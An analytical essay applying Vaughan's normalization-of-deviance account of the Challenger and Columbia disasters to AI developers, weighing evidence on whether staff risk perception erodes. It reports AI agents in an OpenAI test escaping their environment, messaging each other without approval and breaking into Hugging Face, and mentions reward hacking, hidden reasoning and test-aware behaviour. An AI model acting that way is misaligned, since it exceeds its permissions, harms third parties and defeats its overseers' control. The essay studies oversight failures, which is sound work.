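OpenAI's earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, allows that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, in which case the company would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". Experience with released models could reveal when that point has come if the harms start small. But if a harm appears only above some level of ability, the first sign of it from a released model could be the disaster itself, so the company would have to rely on tests done before release to decide.

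## How organisations come to treat anomalies as normal

A pre-release test does not protect people if the developer later changes which results it considers acceptable. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalization of deviance by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. She argued that an organisation's standards can slip without anyone breaking the rules or knowingly gambling, because each departure that does no harm becomes the new standard. These changes happen through official decisions, so they can also make the hazard seem less risky to people who have never been exposed to it.

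### The O-rings on Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments, helped lift the shuttle off the ground. Each joint between segments had two rubber seals called O-rings, the second as a backup, and putty to shield them from the burning fuel. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that neither NASA nor Thiokol had originally expected hot gas to touch the rings at all.

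On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one O-ring. The shuttle returned safely, and engineers found no more erosion in that type of joint for over two years. When it reappeared in 1984, Thiokol had already calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal. The acceptable amount of erosion therefore rose from zero to 0.090 inches, with a safety margin of about 5%.

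| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion | Kept flying, and did not raise it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Erosion of up to 0.090 inches was no reason to stop launches |
| January 1985 | Gas got past a first ring and heated the backup | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
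| April 1985 | 0.171 inches of erosion in a first ring, and damage to its backup | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

The 0.171 inches of erosion was nearly twice the supposed maximum. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, explained that the maximum applied only to rings that sealed, and this ring had never sealed. A leak check had missed the fault because the test pressure was too low, and NASA had since raised it. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, objected that if the analysis had failed for one kind of joint, it was suspect for the others too.

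The stronger leak check also made erosion more common, because it blew holes in the putty. The share of flights with damage to the seals near the booster's nozzle rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as NASA raised the test pressure in two steps. Both organisations knew about this side effect but wanted to be sure that each ring sealed.

On 27 January 1986, the night before Challenger's launch, the forecast was for freezing weather. Thiokol's engineers knew that cold rubber springs back into shape slowly. In one of their tests, a ring at 50°F had not regained contact with the metal after ten minutes. They advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far.

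Engineers normally had to prove that a flight was safe. In a conference call the night before Challenger's launch, managers asked them to prove that it was unsafe, and the engineers didn't have enough data to do so. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, voted without the engineers and approved the launch. The joints were at about 31°F the next morning. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

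### Did NASA believe the flight was safe?

Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the decision to launch Challenger was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. Managers had the warnings but sincerely believed the risk was acceptable, partly because they had completed all the required reviews. She later wrote in a chapter of *NASA Cultures* that NASA staff were convinced they had done everything possible to make missions safe by following the rules.

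NASA's rules allowed it to accept a known weakness in the shuttle's booster joint. In 1982 it recognised that the joint's backup ring might not work and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. This should have ruled out the design, because shuttle parts of this kind had to have a backup, but managers signed a waiver. The official who approved it told the Commission that the booster had seemed "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

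The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. After a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) rejected that comparison. Someone who plays Russian roulette knows they might die, whereas NASA's managers assessed one launch at a time and saw no such danger. If the Board is right, the managers' main problem was low risk perception rather than high risk tolerance.

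However, some people at NASA and Thiokol did not think the rings were safe, and some did not follow the rules. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his superiors in writing that a joint failure could kill the crew. A colleague began a memo that October with the word "HELP!" The Commission found that NASA's booster managers had failed to tell more senior officials about the launch constraint, although the rules required them to.

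Boisjoly saw more risk as the damage worsened, while the official assessment stayed reassuring. A 1985 survey of the engineers closest to the rings might therefore have found growing concern. Researchers who survey staff at an AI developer should compare the answers of those who handle warnings and those who decide on releases, since an average could hide a difference between the two groups.

### The same pattern on Columbia

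During Columbia's last launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the wing. Sixteen days later, the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing all seven crew members.

As with damaged O-rings, the design rules did not allow foam strikes. But NASA had always expected to replace some of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles after each flight, so when foam damaged tiles on the first mission in 1981, staff treated it as a maintenance problem. The Board found that NASA then added each worse strike to its record of past experience, which stretched like an "elastic waistband". In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit a booster. Managers gave the event a lower classification than similar earlier events and postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight.

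The burden of proof reversed again. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite pictures of the damage. Managers told them to show a "mandatory need", but the engineers needed the pictures to find out how serious the damage was.

NASA had made many reforms after Challenger. It reviewed its lists of dangerous parts, brought astronauts into management and created a new safety office. Vaughan, who worked for the Board, found that the new office lacked the direct authority the Commission had recommended, and that budget cuts later reduced safety staff again. Some reforms contributed to the problem. NASA introduced the term "in-family" for faults within its past experience so that unfamiliar faults would get more attention, but as a result familiar ones, such as foam strikes, got less. The number of changes also convinced many staff that NASA was no longer the same agency that had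 lost Challenger.

The foam problem seems to have become even more normal than the O-ring problem. Engineers wrote a series of increasingly worried memos about the O-rings before the Challenger accident, but the Board found no such series about foam before Columbia's last flight.

### How a standard outlives the people who set it

NASA's leaders changed during the 17 years and 87 missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Someone who joined in 2000 would have learned from colleagues, flight reviews and risk classifications to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, even without having seen the strikes of the 1980s. For this reason, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA could not solve its problems just by replacing people.

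Normalization differs from habituation mainly in that newcomers inherit it. A habituated person may recover after a break, and a newcomer starts without the habituation. But once an organisation has accepted an anomaly, a newcomer may read every document carefully and still underestimate the risk. To find out why, researchers would have to trace the decision back to the first time someone accepted the anomaly and check what evidence they had.

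Vaughan calls another part of the process structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's structure keeps people who could act on a problem from seeing how serious it is. This can happen without anyone concealing anything, because specialists know only their own area and each level of management passes a shorter summary to the next. Before the Challenger accident, several of NASA's most senior launch officials did not know that Thiokol was worried about cold O-rings. During Columbia's flight, engineers reported that their analysis of the foam strike was incomplete and uncertain, but a manager left out these doubts when he summarised it for the team in charge of the mission.

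### Evidence from other industries

*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) covers 33 studies from industries including health care, oil, rail and aviation. It describes a loop in which staff take a shortcut, often to save time, see no harm result and take it again. In hospitals, clinicians sometimes disconnect monitors before a patient has fully woken from anaesthesia so that the next operation can start sooner. On some railway journeys, drivers pass caution signals the whole way and come to give them little weight.

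Safety measures can also encourage shortcuts. Some of the studies suggest that staff who see a new safeguard as a solution rather than a backup may stop taking older precautions. If this applies to AI, a better monitoring system could lead a developer to test its models less thoroughly.

Barkett and colleagues say the review found consistent evidence of these dynamics in every industry it covered, and infer that the dynamics are inherent in managing risk under competitive pressure. The review can't support that conclusion. It included only studies that discussed normalization, so it was bound to find normalization in each industry. In their review, Sedlar and colleagues classed 13 of the 33 studies as conceptual articles, did not formally grade the quality of any study, and called their own model preliminary.

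The review also uses a broader definition than Vaughan's, which includes individuals who become desensitised to risk, such as experienced pilots who grow used to flying in bad weather. Vaughan argued that individual complacency could not explain why NASA kept flying the shuttle. Some of the 33 studies are therefore closer to the research on habituation than to her account of Challenger.

### Four mechanisms at AI developers

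In their September 2026 paper, Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind normalization and argue that all four operate in AI. Their historical examples come from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Challenger disaster, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

| Mechanism | Historical example | Proposed equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure makes safety work seem like an obstacle | NASA was behind on its launch schedule | Companies, and the United States and China, compete to be first |
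| False assurance from prior success treats a lack of disaster as proof of safety | The shuttle kept returning with eroded rings | Models pass their tests and their release causes no catastrophe |
| Structural secrecy keeps warnings from people who could act on them | Three Mile Island's operators handled small faults informally, without reporting them | Safety teams' concerns may not reach or influence those who decide on releases |
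| Erosion of independent oversight leaves companies to check themselves | Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

The evidence is much better for some of these mechanisms than for others. Outsiders can easily see that AI companies compete and write their own safety policies. It is harder for them to tell whether warnings fail to reach senior managers, and on this point Barkett and colleagues rely largely on researchers who resigned and said their company had put products before safety. "Erosion" may also be the wrong word for the last mechanism, since AI developers have never had a strong independent regulator whose standards could slip.

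Barkett and colleagues also claim that the burden of proof has already reversed in AI, as it did on the eve of Challenger's launch. But three of the four works they cite for this date from 2014 to 2018, before today's competition to release chatbots began. Those works can explain why companies might demand proof of danger before delaying a model, but they can't show whether any company does so now. Records of release meetings would be better evidence, because they could show what managers asked of staff who wanted to wait.

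The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has been cited as evidence of false assurance. But OpenAI paused training afterwards, which does not fit normalisation, where a company would analyse the event, accept it and carry on. It would be more worrying if staff came to regard later incidents, no worse than this one, as "in-family" and so did not pause.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot offer a smoking gun" and argue that full proof usually appears only after a disaster, when investigators can read an organisation's records.

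The security researcher Johann Rehberger uses the term more narrowly. In an essay quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), he argues that companies increasingly let AI systems take important actions without human checks because "it worked last time". His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. A company that has suffered no successful attack may wrongly conclude that its system is secure.

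This version of the claim is easier to test than the one about catastrophe. Researchers can attack a system repeatedly and measure how often they succeed, then check whether the company has reduced human oversight even though that rate has not fallen. Such a result would show that the company trusted its models too much in everyday use, but not that staff had come to see a catastrophe as less likely.

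### How far the comparison with NASA holds

Studies of disasters cannot show how often normalisation leads to disaster. Suppose 1,000 organisations let their safety standards slip and ten of them have a disaster. Investigators who study those ten will find slipping standards every time, although the other 990 had no disaster. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how normalisation works but not how often it ends in failure.

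According to Vaughan, anomalies affected many parts of the shuttle on every mission, and NASA engineers had to decide which ones mattered. They halted flights for faults that seemed clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. O-ring erosion and foam strikes are famous because NASA was wrong to accept them, but few people hear about the anomalies it accepted correctly. To measure how dangerous it is to accept an anomaly, researchers would need to track all anomalies from the start, including those that never caused harm.

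Barkett and colleagues also point out that AI failures are harder to inspect. An engineer can measure a burnt ring and compare it with a design that allows no burning. An AI developer may struggle to tell whether odd behaviour is a dangerous sign or just how the model works, and has few established standards to compare it with. Barkett and colleagues think this makes normalization more likely, because people can't correct problems they can't see. The shortage of standards also makes their claim harder to test, because if a company had no standard to begin with, nobody can show that it departed from one.

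AI developers can collect some kinds of evidence much faster than NASA could. The Challenger disaster happened on only the 25th shuttle launch, and freezing weather was rare in Florida, so NASA had little evidence about launching in the cold. A developer can run the same test on a model thousands of times and vary one condition at a time. This helps only if the test resembles real use and the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test.

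AI companies also talk about these dangers more openly than NASA or Boeing did. They employ safety teams, publish research on how their models could escape control and sometimes publicise their concern. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness of a risk does not prevent normalization if the structures that cause it remain, though they admit that this is hard to verify.

The Columbia accident is the best evidence that knowing about normalization is not enough to prevent it. After losing Challenger's crew, NASA received a detailed public report on the causes and promised to put safety before its schedule. Vaughan's book on the subject had been in print for seven years when Columbia was lost. NASA still came to treat another anomaly as normal. However, part of the pressure on NASA came from Congress and the White House, which set its budget. AI companies have more control over their spending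 and release dates, so they may be better able to act on what they know, unless competition leaves them with as little choice.

### Telling learning from normalization

A developer that relaxes a safety rule may have learned that the rule was unnecessary, or it may have come to treat the risk as normal. Barkett and colleagues propose telling these apart by checking whether policy changes follow new safety information or competitive events. They also expect a company that is learning to clarify or strengthen its definitions of dangerous capabilities. They expect a company that is normalizing the risk to make its policy language more permissive and to further entrench clauses that let it adjust its safeguards to match competitors.

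But NASA might have passed this test because, judged by dates alone, it responded to safety information at every step. It accepted 0.090 inches of erosion after Thiokol had produced a calculation and a laboratory result. It imposed the launch constraint after the worst damage up to that point, and it justified later flights with the results of a better leak check.

That information did not explain the anomalies. The Board found that NASA's engineers understood what was happening to the O-rings and the foam but never understood why. Their tests showed how much damage the shuttle could survive, but not how to return to the original standard of no damage. A stricter version of the test would therefore be whether the new information explained the anomaly and justified changing the original standard, or showed only that the latest departure had done no harm.

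## What staff at AI developers have overlooked and what has alarmed them

Direct evidence from AI companies is recent and mixed. In the summer of 2026, staff at OpenAI saw warning signs for about eight weeks before they fully responded. That same year, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers asked for the means to slow AI development, some employees resigned, and OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training.

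### Eight weeks of warning signs at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which covers OpenAI's longer technical report, describe what staff knew and did beforehand.

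| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent taking part in unauthorised messaging, and agents using the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July incident were still unaware of the messaging |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents exchanging messages | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
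| 5 July | Heavy activity by agents had knocked out an internal service the day before | Security staff opened an incident and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed |
| 19 July | Another alert flagged unusual activity | Staff began to stop the evaluation and opened a broad investigation |

By 19 July, Hugging Face had told the public about the break-in, but not who was behind it. OpenAI's staff made the connection the next day.

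Staff might have become so used to reward hacking, in which models find unintended ways to score well on tests, that they took the agents' messages for more of the same. OpenAI traces the problem back about a decade, to an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Most cases are still simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website.

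But staff responded more strongly as the signs repeated over those eight weeks, and habituation should have weakened their response. This doesn't rule out habituation, because the signs also became more serious and different people may have dealt with them. Staff could also have habituated to cheating in the years before May. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare the June response with how staff reacted when they first saw models cheat in such ways, and check whether staff took an unfamiliar kind of alert more seriously. It has published no such comparison, so the public record does not establish habituation.

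It doesn't establish normalization of deviance either. NASA managers knew the shuttle had been damaged on earlier flights and cited its survival to justify the next one. If OpenAI's leaders did not know about the messaging, as the company says, they can't have used the June decision this way on 5 July.

OpenAI's account gives more support to a failure of communication. The people who decided in July whether testing could resume lacked information held by the team that saw the messages in May. This resembles what Vaughan called structural secrecy, and it can happen in a company where everyone is worried. However, it can't explain the decision of 27 June, because the responders had by then connected the alert to the messages. OpenAI has not said why the information from May went no further. The company also has an interest in this explanation, because Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed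 it that week and it would be more damaging if its leaders had known and carried on.

The on-call staff may simply have underestimated what the agents could do. The evaluation tested hacking skill, so suspicious activity was to be expected. Suppose 1% of tests become dangerous, and an alert goes off in 90% of dangerous tests and 50% of harmless hacking tests. An alert then raises the chance of danger from 1% to only 1.8%. If harmless activity set off the alert just 1% of the time, as it might in ordinary office work, an alert would raise the chance to 48%.

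These numbers are invented, and they only partly excuse the decision. Even at a 1.8% chance of a break-in, stopping would be worthwhile if a break-in were more than 56 times as bad as an interrupted test. Besides the alert, the responders had found agents exchanging messages in a way nobody had approved, which should happen much less often in a harmless test than in a break-in.

Underestimation counts as erosion only if exposure caused it. Staff might have thought the agents incapable of a serious break-in because they had spent months with weaker models that were incapable of one. Or they might never have thought carefully about what many agents could do together, in which case they had no accurate sense of the danger to lose. Notes from the on-call discussion could help distinguish these possibilities. "They always do this" would suggest normalization, "they can't get any further" would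 suggest underestimation, and a discussion that never mentioned the messages would suggest that the information had been lost again.

OpenAI concedes that the wider implications "were not yet understood" at the time, and writes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Hindsight also makes those signals look clearer than they were. The table above lists four warnings in a row, but staff saw them among many other alerts, most of which presumably came to nothing. Nobody can judge how bad the decision was without knowing how many similar alerts staff correctly dismissed in June.

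Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN report from September 2026, says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the New York Times in February that he thought something would go wrong with someone's AI system, adding "Hopefully not ours". A company's leaders can therefore expect that an accident will happen and still fail to prevent a particular one. Perceiving risk, as a survey would measure it, is different from noticing that a dangerous event has begun.

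### A letter from more than a thousand employees

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", the letter in which they asked for tools to slow automated AI development. The public list of signatories, as saved that day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The next day, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 signatures, and by September KSL reported nearly 1,400.

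Mowshowitz (2026), *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, includes the full text of the employees' letter. The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing that research, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

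Because the request is so modest, people with very different views of the danger could sign it. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan. His colleague Leo Gao described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that people must slow to survive. Mowshowitz thinks the letter is deliberately vague to attract more signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the letter plays down the danger. He argued that nobody would leave a bridge open if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

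A signature is therefore weak evidence of how much risk someone perceives. The comments some signatories added are more useful, because a few describe a change of mind. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and now rather wished it were harder. Another OpenAI employee, Vie McCoy, wrote that recent events had shown that alignment needs more resources than people had thought. Both had become more worried while working at a frontier developer, whereas we would expect erosion to make them less worried. But only 70 of the 1,134 signatories left a public comment, and people who had become calmer had little reason to sign.

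Mowshowitz also quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the evening of 28 July, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The 96% of staff who did not sign were not necessarily calm. Some had probably not seen the letter on its first day, and others may have feared AI but distrusted governments. Not all the signatories were insiders in the sense used here. The list includes a recruiter and several people in sales, who may not have worked with unreleased models. But senior scientists were well represented, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

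Anthropic's larger share could mean that its staff had seen more alarming models, or it could reflect whom the company hires. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. If a company attracts worried people, its average concern can stay high even if each employee becomes calmer after joining. Selection works in the opposite direction when worried people leave, and a survey of current staff would not separate the two effects.

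The number of signatures on a letter is a poor measure of trends in concern. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a statement that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported at the time. The 2026 letter had almost ninety times as many signatures on its first day. But the 2024 signatories were accusing their current or former employers, while OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the 2026 letter. The increase therefore reflects the much lower risk to most signatories as well as any growth in concern.

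### Those who resign and those who stay

Jacob Coxon is listed among the July signatories. Six weeks later he resigned from Anthropic, writing that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". KSL describes him as a relatively junior researcher, aged 27, and notes that resignations over safety are not new. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over concerns about its approach to safety.

Coxon's case shows that a worried employee can join collective action before leaving, but not how much departures change a company's average estimate of risk. Suppose 100 of Anthropic's 5,567 employees put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, while the rest put it at 10%. If all 100 resigned, the average would fall from 10.7% to 10%, a change that a company-wide survey could easily miss. But if five of them worked in a safety team of 20, that team's average would fall from 20% to 10%. Departures therefore matter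 most in the small groups that interpret warnings and advise on releases.

Researchers could check in a year how many of the 867 named signatories still work for the same employer, and compare them with colleagues of similar seniority who did not sign. If both groups leave at the same rate, departures probably do little to change the mix of views among staff. If signatories leave twice as fast, part of any later calm would come from worried people leaving rather than from psychological changes in those who stay. The test would miss the anonymous signatories, who may include those with the most reason to fear for their jobs.

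News reports disagree about the estimate given by Evan Hubinger, the senior Anthropic employee who publicly agreed with Coxon. Axios reported that he put the chance of catastrophe within a decade above 10%, while KSL reported that he put it below 10%. Hubinger clarified that he was not describing today's models, and pointed to an Anthropic risk report that concludes present AI has little chance of gaining such power.

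His distinction between present and future models matters for the whole claim because staff could keep warning that some future model may kill everyone while judging each current model safe enough to use. They might sound just as afraid of the next model in interviews every year, while their judgement of the current one eroded without anyone noticing. Alarming statements about the distant future are therefore weak evidence that risk perception has not eroded. Insiders' views of existing models are more relevant.

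### Doubts about models that already exist

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They described unreleased models so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The sources said these models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop.

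These people had spent time close to the models and had become or remained afraid of them. If exposure always dulled risk perception, they should have been among the calmest people in the industry. The report also describes concern about specific model behaviors, such as getting better at gaming training rewards and showing less of their reasoning. That concern looks more like a response to information than a general mood.

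Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This resembles the gap between engineers and managers before the Challenger accident. If the employees are right, the people with the most power over releases may perceive less risk than the people who know the models best. In that case, executives would perceive less risk because they see less of the evidence, and more exposure to the models might make them more careful.

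However, employees can observe an executive's decisions but not the beliefs behind them, and an executive who goes ahead may have low risk perception or high risk tolerance. Other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, which is a complaint about risk tolerance. Executives' public statements do not suggest complacency either. KSL reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even at a cost.

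Anonymity lets the report's sources speak more freely, and a journalist can still check who they are, but readers can't tell how many of them work with the models, how many made each claim, or whether the same people were already worried two years ago. Some of those who described the debate over training new models worked outside the companies. If that group had consisted of exactly 24 employees, it would have been about 0.15% of the 16,040 people LinkedIn listed at OpenAI and Anthropic in July. People who talk to a reporter are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues. The statement that "many employees" share the sources' doubts is the sources' own estimate.

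Mills's report is therefore good evidence that some insiders have kept their sense of danger. We can infer little from it about how strong that sense is in the average insider, and nothing about whether it has grown or weakened.

### Pauses and delays

Companies' actions are easier to verify than their employees' feelings. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and tests suggesting that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

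The pause shows that OpenAI could still react strongly, but it does little to test the claim about gradual growth, which concerns periods when nothing terrible happens. A company whose models have just broken into another company's systems has an obvious reason to stop, however relaxed its staff were the month before. Customers, regulators and lawyers would have wanted a response even if nobody inside OpenAI had felt more afraid. The second reason, a test result, is more relevant because it is a warning that comes before any harm. But OpenAI acted on both reasons at once, so outsiders can't tell whether the test result alone would have led to a pause.

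For this reason, Anthropic's delay is better evidence. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

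If that account is right, Anthropic tightened its standard without suffering a new failure, whereas normalization would have loosened it. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that after training any model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to improve the capabilities of later models. Anthropic intends this as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. The wait might also affect how staff judge a model, because they could study it for two weeks before they come to depend on it for capabilities research. But 14 days is short compared with the months over which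 familiarity might develop, and Lotz does not suggest that Anthropic designed the wait with this in mind.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the weeks of the delay on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose such a trick. Amodei also published his essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when its reputation for responsibility had direct financial value. Both the possible overlap with planned training and the timing of the essay make the delay a less reliable sign of what people at Anthropic believe, though it may still have been genuine.

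Even a sincere delay may be too short to reduce the danger enough. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomes Amodei's essay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. But he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that developers should pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes that people can build AI safely if they make the right choices.

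They could disagree because years inside AI companies have eroded Amodei's risk perception, because he knows more about the available safeguards, or because he worries more that an authoritarian state will build powerful AI first. His history doesn't suggest that his concern has faded. He says he began working on AI's risks as early as 2016, and in 2026 he described the present as "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". A commenter on StanislavKrym's post writes that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of doom at around 15 to 25%.

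A stable estimate like this is hard to interpret because it refers to the whole future of AI. Someone who foresaw today's models ten years ago has no reason to raise their estimate just because those models have arrived. A constant estimate would be a sign of erosion if it referred to the model a company is currently training, because that estimate ought to rise as models become more dangerous.

### Whether faster progress explains the alarm

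Insiders may overlook risk when capabilities grow in small steps, but large steps could still alarm them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the movement for a slowdown to a summer of "extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities". Data that OpenAI published in November allow a rough check.

The data concern log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and the passage has *N* pieces, then:

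log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed how well 13 OpenAI models predicted the same body of the company's code, which the models had not seen in training. Log-perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

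The timing fits, as the letter came five months after the change, Coxon's resignation seven months after it and Mills's report nine. If the baseline moves halfway towards the latest model each year, a sevenfold acceleration would make the felt gap about four times as large within a year. OpenAI's staff could also see the change as it happened, whereas outsiders learned the figures only in November. Part of the insiders' alarm may therefore have come from information that other people lacked. That would be a justified rise in perceived risk, and it could have hidden any erosion happening at the same time.

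But it is unclear how much faster AI was improving in ways that staff would notice. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR reported in a short December note that two broader indexes of capability, including Epoch AI's, show no matching break. METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use additional output. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also points out that the measure applies to raw models before reinforcement learning teaches them to solve problems and write code. Staff mostly work with models after that stage.

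Even if the acceleration was real, it may have been temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this view, progress should slow again when the backlog runs out. This matters less for staff psychology than for forecasting next year's models, because staff would have experienced a sudden jump whatever its cause.

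nostalgebraist (2024) observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and at Anthropic only in late 2025. If faster progress causes alarm, concern should have grown at OpenAI about a year before it grew at Anthropic, but the evidence is too thin to tell whether it did. Anthropic's higher share of signatures in July 2026 could reflect its more recent acceleration, or it could reflect a tendency to recruit worried people. The OpenAI employees who complained in June 2024 did so before the company had released its first reasoning model, so at least some alarm needs another explanation.

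The signatories gave several reasons for their alarm. Micah Carroll of OpenAI mentioned speed, writing that new models which raise the stakes would arrive every couple of weeks. A Google DeepMind employee wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not whether it will keep doing so when it matters. The letter emphasises automated research. All these concerns came in the same few months as the Hugging Face incident, so one burst of alarm can't show which of them caused it.

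Future changes in staff concern could be more informative. If speed was the main cause, staff should become calmer when progress slows, as expected if their baseline moves. If the incident was the main cause, alarm should fade after a long period without another. If staff are afraid because they can't verify that a model is safe, they should stay afraid until someone finds a way to do so. The first two patterns would be worrying because concern would fall without new evidence of safety.

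### What surveys of researchers can add

A survey can reach people who don't voice their views in letters or interviews. Fortune cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The figure was 10% for a question specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI.

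These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by all routes combined. Naming a particular route probably makes it easier to imagine. A change of wording was enough to double the estimate, which could mislead anyone trying to measure erosion. If a company asked its staff the specific question one year and the general one the next, perceived risk could appear to halve although nobody had changed their mind.

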